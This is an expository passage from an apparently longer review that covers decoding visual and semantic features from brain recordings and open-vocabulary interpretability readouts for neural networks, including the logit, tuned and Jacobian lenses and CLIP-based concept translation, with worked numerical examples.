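Decoding new categories may still be possible. Shirakawa and colleagues also simulated brain recordings and varied the number of clusters in the training data while keeping the number of examples fixed. The decoder never identified a new cluster when it was trained on only a few, but with enough training clusters it identified new ones as accurately as familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in the feature space, so the training data had to cover the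 space's main directions but didn't have to fill it.

In this respect, Horikawa and Kamitani's 150 deliberately varied categories may be more useful than a much larger set of photographs from only 40 groups. The 374 clips of Wen and colleagues might also be varied enough for many new words, but only a test with held-out categories could show this. One could remove every clip containing a bird, refit the decoder, and check whether the existing readout still returns "bird" for birds in the test film.

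Shirakawa and colleagues also compared methods for reconstructing pictures, and that comparison favoured a method from their own research group. The cluster test doesn't depend on that comparison. The test's main limitations are that it used one person's recordings and CLIP's feature space, so the failure rate could be different for AlexNet's layer 7.

Researchers still use the original division of NSD into training and test photographs. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports results on it and on the recordings from Horikawa and Kamitani's experiment, where the test categories are new.

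### Choosing voxels separately for each feature

Even a varied set of training pictures can be too small. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2026), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, point out that n training vectors can span at most n dimensions. If a feature space has more dimensions than that, a ridge decoder's predictions can't cover all of them, whether or not the pictures form clusters.

They measure the damage by finding the best vector that any weighted sum of the training vectors could produce. This is the point in the decoder's range closest to the true vector. The decoder's squared error then splits into two parts:

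total error = avoidable error + unavoidable error

The avoidable error is the squared distance from the decoder's estimate to the best available point. The unavoidable error is the squared distance from that point to the true vector.

In the giraffe example, the true vector is (1, 0, 5) and the best available point is (1, 0, 0), so the unavoidable error is 5² = 25. The estimate (2, 1.2, 0) adds an avoidable error of 1² + 1.2² = 2.44. About 91% of the total error would remain even if the brain recordings contained no noise.

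Otsuka and colleagues applied this to real recordings, using 1,200 training pictures and VGG19 features, which have around a million dimensions. The test pictures came from categories absent from the training set. The unavoidable error was 70% of the total for natural photographs and 40% for artificial shapes. This error was still large when the training and test pictures shared categories, so the new categories weren't its only cause.

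The unavoidable error depends only on the pictures, so a laboratory can calculate it before scanning anyone. Wen and colleagues could have run a proposed film and a set of giraffe photographs through AlexNet and measured how much of the giraffe vectors the decoder would be unable to reproduce. For category labels, the portion of that missing part that affects the logits is more relevant than the whole.

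As a remedy for output dimension collapse, Otsuka and colleagues examine a *sparse* decoder, which predicts each feature from its own small selection of voxels. The derivation of the collapse assumes that all features share the same voxels. When they don't, the weights m can differ between features, so the estimate no longer has to be a weighted sum of whole training vectors.

Suppose there is one training recording, with brain activity (1, 1) and feature vector (1, 1). A decoder that uses both voxels to predict both features can only produce vectors whose two numbers are equal. With a negligible regularization penalty, it turns the new activity (2, 0) into (1, 1). If the decoder instead predicts the first feature from only the first voxel and the second feature from only the second voxel, the same activity gives (2, 0), which the first decoder could not produce.

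This works only if the decoder selects the right voxels; choosing them at random doesn't reduce the error. In the example, the training recording doesn't show which voxel belongs to which feature, because both were equally active. According to earlier theory that Otsuka and colleagues cite, the number of recordings needed grows in proportion to s × log(d), where d is the number of voxels and s is the number that a feature depends on. If each feature depended on 50 of the 10,214 voxels that Wen and colleagues identified in the visual cortex, this product would be only about 460. If a feature depends on thousands of voxels, selecting them helps much less.

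Otsuka and colleagues compared sparse and ordinary decoders on real brain recordings, using between 150 and 1,200 training pictures. Sparse decoders had a modestly lower error for VGG19 features and no advantage for CLIP features. One likely reason for the small benefit is that noise in the recordings makes it hard to identify the relevant voxels. Another is that CLIP spreads information over many features, so each feature may depend on many voxels.

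Otsuka and colleagues say the same may be true of fully connected layers, which include AlexNet's layer 7. Wen and colleagues would face a further obstacle, because each of their principal components mixes all the features in the layer. Even if they estimated the components with a sparse regression, converting them back to features would only give combinations of the components they had kept, so they would have to replace the PCA step as well as the regression.

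Horikawa and Kamitani had already used sparse regression, with at most 1,000 voxels for each feature. Their decoder therefore wasn't subject to the strict limit that applies to ridge regression. But they report qualitatively similar results with other regression models, so sparsity may not have been essential to their success with new categories.

Shirakawa and colleagues warn that more flexible, non-linear decoders can also learn to produce only outputs like those in their training data, and may be more prone to it because they fit the examples more closely.

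### From single words to sentences

Decoding a different feature space also changes the range of possible descriptions. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, estimated the vectors that a language model produces for whole captions. This method needs no list of categories and can distinguish "a bird eats a snake" from "a snake eats a bird", which contain the same words.

*High-level visual representations in the human brain* provides independent evidence that such vectors are related to visual brain activity. It reports that language-model vectors for scene captions can predict activity across many higher visual areas while people look at those scenes. The prediction is linear, as in the brain models of Wen and colleagues.

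Horikawa recorded the brain activity of six people watching short videos and collected written captions for the videos. A linear regression with an L2 penalty learned to estimate the captions' vectors from activity across the whole brain. To turn an estimated vector into text, the method searches for a sentence whose own vector matches it:

1. Start from a placeholder with no meaning.
2. Hide some of the words, or insert blanks between them.
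3. Have a second language model suggest words for the blanks.
4. Compute the vector of each new sentence and keep the sentences that best match the estimate from the brain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 100 rounds in total.

The descriptions started as fragments and became coherent sentences about the videos. Horikawa used each description to pick out the correct video from 100 candidates and succeeded about half the time, compared with 1% for guessing. These tests used recordings averaged over five viewings. The method also produced descriptions of videos that people were recalling.

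The structure of a fluent sentence could come from the language model that suggests the words, so Horikawa looked for evidence that it came from the brain recordings. In one test, the finished descriptions matched the estimated vectors better in their original order than in any version with all the words shuffled. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the search had already selected the original sentences for their match with those vectors.

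Comparisons with people's captions avoid that problem, since the search didn't use the captions of the test videos. Shuffling the words made the descriptions worse at distinguishing the correct video's captions from those of other videos, even for the most fluent shuffled versions. Horikawa also trained the decoder on captions with their words in random order. The same search then produced incoherent strings of relevant words, so the word-suggesting model doesn't impose a sensible structure on every input.

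Horikawa also ran the search on the exact vectors of known captions. The search usually recovered the original wording, though it worked less well on long captions. This suggests that, for short captions, most errors come from estimating the vectors rather than from turning them into text. The main text of Wen and colleagues reports no check of this kind.

The decoder still has limits without a fixed list of words. If the regression uses the same voxels for every feature, its output is still a weighted sum of the training captions' vectors. The search can combine words in new ways, but the sentence it looks for is one whose vector matches such a sum. The test videos were new to the decoder, but they could still show familiar kinds of events. A stricter test would remove every training video of people eating, for example, and check whether the method could still describe a meal.

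## Readouts with an open vocabulary

Horikawa's descriptions of videos needed no list of categories because the decoded vectors came from a language model. Language models also have a fixed list of labels, but it is very long. Their output layer gives a logit to every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Researchers have used this layer to find words for vectors from the middle of the model. AlexNet's output layer has only 1,000 labels, but an image network can use the vocabulary of a model trained on pictures and captions.

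### Applying the output layer early

GPT-2 is a *transformer*. For each token in a text, its largest version has a vector of 1,600 numbers, and each of its 48 layers adds something to that vector:

h(next layer) = h + F(h)

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, which adjusts its mean and scale, and multiplies it by the output layer's weights W:

logits = W × norm(h of the last layer)

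In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied the same formula to vectors from earlier layers, a method called the *logit lens*. It skips the remaining layers, as if everything they add were zero, and requires no training or labelled examples.

On GPT-2, the lens often gave sensible results. After the words "model with 175", middle layers predicted "million", though the last layer predicted a comma and the actual next word was "billion". After "an aut", an early prediction was "oreceptor", which later became the correct "oregressive". But the lens also missed some information. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" ranked low until the last few layers, although the model must have kept enough information about the first one to copy it.

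The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, but nostalgebraist points out that nothing guarantees this. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same answers, and the lens would then return nonsense. Transformers are still likely to share coordinates across layers, because each layer adds to the previous vector instead of replacing it, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over one big one.

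AlexNet has no such additions. Its layers 6 and 7 both produce 4,096 numbers, so one could feed layer 6's vectors to layer 8, but there is no reason to expect the first number in layer 6 to be related to the first number in layer 7.

The assumption also fails in some transformers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was also biased towards certain tokens whatever the text. The KL divergence between its probabilities and the model's own, each averaged over many texts, was about 4 to 5 bits, while the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

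### Training a correction for each layer

Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer, keeping the model frozen:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Training makes the tuned lens's probabilities match those of the model's last layer as closely as possible. For the largest GPT-2, the lens's matrix A has about 2.6 million numbers, whereas a new output layer would have 80 million. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model family tested.

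"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" argues that training on the model's own outputs instead of human labels doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned. This keeps out information from outside the model, but the lens could still learn to perform computation that the model does in its later layers.

Suppose a model's vectors have two numbers, and its output layer uses the first as the logit for "France" and the second as the logit for "Paris". Given the text "The capital of the country that contains Lyon is", a middle layer produces (1, 0) and the last layer produces (0, 1), so the model answers "Paris". The logit lens returns "France" for the middle layer. A tuned lens trained on texts like this one learns a matrix that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so it returns "Paris".

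If both layers use the same coordinates, the middle layer holds France, and later layers look up the capital. In that case, the tuned lens has supplied an answer that the model hadn't yet computed. But if the middle layer swaps the two words' coordinates, it already holds Paris, and the logit lens is wrong. The training data and the fitted matrix are the same in both cases, so a good fit doesn't show which word is right.

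Belrose and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model. In one layer of Pythia-410M, they found the directions with the most influence on the lens, removed each from the model's vectors and measured the change in the model's output. A direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. This is good evidence that the lens doesn't exploit irrelevant patterns. It doesn't rule out the Lyon problem, though, because if the middle layer represents France, removing the direction for France will change both the lens's "Paris" and the model's.

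### Measuring the effect of small changes

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens that avoids fitting the model's outputs. They nudge each number in a middle-layer vector and calculate how much each number in the final vectors changes, both at the same token and at later ones. The table of these rates of change is a *Jacobian*. They average it over 1,000 texts to get one matrix J per layer:

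Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The averaging is meant to separate what a vector represents from how the model uses it in a particular text. In texts where the name of a capital should come next, nudging the vector towards France may make "Paris" more likely. In others, it may make "French" more likely, or "France" itself a few words later. If "France" is the most consistent effect, it will dominate the average.

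Gurnee and colleagues tested this with six kinds of prompt where the model needs an intermediate concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. They checked how highly each lens ranked that concept and how well each lens predicted the model's next token.

| Lens | How it corrects for the layer | Finding the intermediate concept | Predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | No correction | Second | Second through most layers |
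| Tuned lens | Fitted to the model's outputs | Worst | Best |
| Jacobian lens | Average effect of small changes | Best | Worst through most layers |

The reversed order suggests that the tuned lens's main strength is also its weakness. On two kinds of prompt it recovered almost none of the concepts. In roughly the first third of the model, its matrix barely changed the directions that the logit lens uses, and nearly all of its advantage came from the constant b, which is the same for every text. Its better predictions there therefore depended little on the vector it was supposed to interpret.

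The Jacobian lens did modestly better than the logit lens on two kinds of prompt and substantially better on the other four. These comparisons used Anthropic's Claude models, so the gap could differ in a small model such as GPT-2, where the logit lens already works fairly well.

A correctly ranked word might not affect the model's answer, so Gurnee and colleagues also edited the vectors. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. When they swapped the lens's "Soccer" direction for its "Rugby" direction, the answer changed from "Soccer" to "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's top five outputs 88% of the time.

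They then took a separate estimate of each concept's vector and split it into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part succeeded 59% of the time, although it held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size, succeeded 5% of the time. The lens therefore finds directions that strongly influence the model's reports.

That influence varies with the subject. In a test where the model had to use a concept to work out another fact, swaps at the standard strength redirected the answer in 42 of 48 cases for facts about countries and in none of 48 for relations between numbers.

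A readout with an open vocabulary can also miss information that a probe for one label would find. When Claude read sentences in the past tense, the output of a linear probe for tense rose by about six standard deviations, but the word "past" still ranked low in the Jacobian lens's output. The model continued these sentences in the correct tense, so it was using the information that the lens missed.

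The vocabulary also lacks many words because they consist of several tokens. For a text about blackmail, the lens could return only "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a second lens for about 12,700 whole words by averaging the model's vectors from just before each word appeared, and this lens did return "blackmail". But it sometimes returned the answer too early, as the tuned lens does, and its top ten words included the model's next word only 67% of the time.

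Other methods have a language model write the description. Barez and colleagues describe Patchscopes, which replaces the question mark in a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" with the vector and lets the model continue. This can distort the result because the vector may be unlike anything the model normally receives at that point. LatentQA reduces this problem by fine-tuning a model to answer questions about vectors. However, such a model may infer the original text and answer from that, a failure that Barez and colleagues report is severe and common in existing systems. It is harder to attribute a description to the vector when the readout can do more by itself.

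### Does the architecture force stable directions?

All these lenses use one fixed direction per word, whatever the text. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the design of transformers makes such directions necessary. Their argument has four steps:

1. Transformers pass much of their information through linear steps. The output layer is one, and another is the part of the attention mechanism that carries content from one token's vector to another's.
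2. Suppose one of these steps can recover a feature, such as "this is about France", from any text with the same weighted sum w·h.
3. Two texts with the same value of the feature then have the same w·h, so their vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w.
4. Everything that the weighted sum uses therefore lies along one direction, which doesn't depend on the text.

For example, if w = (1, 0), the vectors (2, 1) and (2, 7) have the same feature value because the second number doesn't affect it.

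The algebra is correct, but step 2 assumes most of the conclusion. If one weighted sum works for every text, its weights w are already a fixed direction. The theorem doesn't show which features of a model can be read this way. The same reasoning applies to AlexNet. Its layer 8 has a fixed row of weights for "king penguin", but that row gives no reason to expect a direction for "indoor".

Saurez and colleagues also tested what happens without a linear output layer. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a non-linear classifier at the end. The classifier reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached only about 20%, still well above the 1% expected from guessing. In some runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. For transformers with an ordinary output layer, they rely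 on earlier work that found the circular pattern. The experiment shows that a network can use information that a linear probe mostly cannot recover. It is weaker evidence that a linear output layer forces a network to store information in a form that a linear probe can recover.

Their second claim is more useful for open vocabularies. If a concept has a stable direction, the vector for its name should point along it, so one could classify texts without training examples. They took a model's vectors for the class names, subtracted their average and labelled each text with the name whose direction fitted best. The texts described the classes without naming them, as in "The fruit associated with Newton's discovery of gravity" for "Apple".

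| Task | Guessing | Llama 3 8B, word directions | Llama 3 8B, own answers | GPT-2 small, word directions | GPT-2 small, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of animal | 16.7% | 84.2% | 99.7% | 25.4% | 35.3% |
| Languages | 16.7% | 89.1% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 15.7% |
| Emotions | 16.7% | 52.4% | 68.4% | 17.4% | 49.8% |
| Fruits | 25.0% | 59.4% | 49.0% | 33.9% | 37.5% |
| Companies | 25.0% | 80.3% | 88.5% | 29.1% | 29.5% |

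The results for Llama 3 8B are impressive for a method without training examples, although each figure comes from the best of the model's many attention heads, which makes the method look better. GPT-2 small has the same linear steps, but the method mostly did poorly on it. The model's own answers distinguished the emotions fairly well, at 49.8%, while the best word directions were close to chance. So words can serve as their own class directions in this architecture, but whether they do seems to depend on the model's size and training.

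### Class weights from written labels

CLIP makes this idea work for pictures. It consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a vector and one that turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Training brings the vectors of matching pictures and captions closer together and pushes mismatched ones apart. A phrase's vector can therefore serve as a row of weights in a classifier:

logit of a phrase = s × cos(image vector, text vector)

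Here s is a fixed scale. Suppose a photograph of a penguin has the image vector (0.6, 0.8), and s is 10. With three phrases on the list, the calculation gives:

| Phrase | Text vector | Cosine | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an image of a bird" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.813 |
| "an image of a flower" | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.164 |
| "an image of a car" | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.022 |

Adding the label "an image of a penguin" requires only its text vector, without collecting penguin photographs or retraining. If that vector is (0.6, 0.8), its cosine with the image's feature vector is 1, and "penguin" becomes the most probable label at 0.548, while "bird" falls to 0.367. CLIP correctly labeled most of the CIFAR-100 pictures this way before any fine-tuning.

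The classifier must still choose from the phrases on the list, and people still choose the wording. "An image of a crane" could mean a bird or a machine, and the text network's training determines which meaning the phrase's vector reflects more strongly. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors also occupy separate regions of the space, which is known as the *modality gap*. A single cosine is therefore weak evidence of whether a phrase fits, and is more informative when compared with the cosines of other phrases.

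### Translating another network's vectors

AlexNet's vectors have a different length from CLIP's and different coordinates, so one can't compare them with phrases directly. Moayeri and colleagues' Text2Concept bridges the gap with a linear map, and Yadid and colleagues followed it in building SING's translator. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the same pictures through both networks and record each picture's vector f in the studied network and z in CLIP. The pictures need no labels.
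2. Fit a matrix T that makes Tf as close as possible to z.
3. Compare Tf with the text vector t of any phrase.

The dot product of Tf and t equals the dot product of f and Tᵀt. Each phrase therefore becomes a row of weights, Tᵀt, in the studied network's own feature space. (Dividing by the length of Tf, as the cosine requires, affects all phrases equally.)

Suppose another network gives the penguin photograph the vector f = (2, 1, 3), and T has the rows (0, 0, 0.2) and (0.4, 0, 0). Then Tf = (0.6, 0.8), the same as CLIP's vector. The row for "penguin" is (0.32, 0, 0.12), and its dot product with f is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The row for "bird" is (0.24, 0, 0.16), which gives 0.96. Both scores are the same as those from CLIP's vector.

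Such maps can fit fairly well, as SING's translator did. In the study by Wen and colleagues, one would replace the labelled photographs, since any phrase could supply weights to apply to the decoded layer 7 vectors. It would not add information that the feature decoder had failed to recover from the brain.

Even an unlimited list of phrases can miss differences between feature vectors. In the example, every phrase gives the second number in f a weight of 0. Some versions of CLIP use vectors of 512 numbers, so T can preserve at most 512 of layer 7's 4,096 dimensions. At least 3,584 directions would have no effect on any phrase's score.

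### Whose meanings the words express

In a translated readout, CLIP's text network determines what "indoor" means, and the studied network only supplies the numbers from which T predicts CLIP's vector. The tuned lens has a similar problem, but its targets come from the model being studied, whereas T's targets come from CLIP, which has learned from captions about almost everything.

Suppose CLIP has a direction for "expensive", and AlexNet has no such direction but responds to shiny surfaces. If expensive cars in the training pictures are usually shiny, T will map shininess onto CLIP's "expensive" direction. The readout will then label many cars correctly, although the concept of price comes entirely from CLIP. A correct word shows that the studied network's vector contains something that predicts that word. This is the readout sense of "semantic", with CLIP in place of human annotators.

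The words can also stop matching what the network does. In SING's jellyfish experiment, the translation changed but the networks' own logits did not.

AlexNet allows a more direct test because layer 8 already has weights for 1,000 named categories. One could write a phrase for each category, such as "an image of a king penguin", and add a small multiple of that phrase's row, Tᵀt, to layer 7's vectors. If the phrase matches a distinction AlexNet makes, the king penguin logit should rise more than the other 999. Otherwise, the direction reflects CLIP's distinctions more than AlexNet's, even if the phrase classifies pictures accurately.

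Another comparison would use pictures that AlexNet gets wrong and CLIP gets right. A faithful translation should reproduce AlexNet's error, whereas a translator that mainly imitates CLIP will tend to correct it. A third comparison would fit T to an AlexNet with random weights. If a phrase worked as well there, its success would not depend on what AlexNet had learned.

Layer 8 has no row for "indoor" to compare with the phrase's direction. One could still check whether adding that direction raises the logits of things found indoors, such as sofas and refrigerators, and lowers those of volcanoes and coral reefs. As with any steering test, random directions of the same length would need to have a smaller effect.
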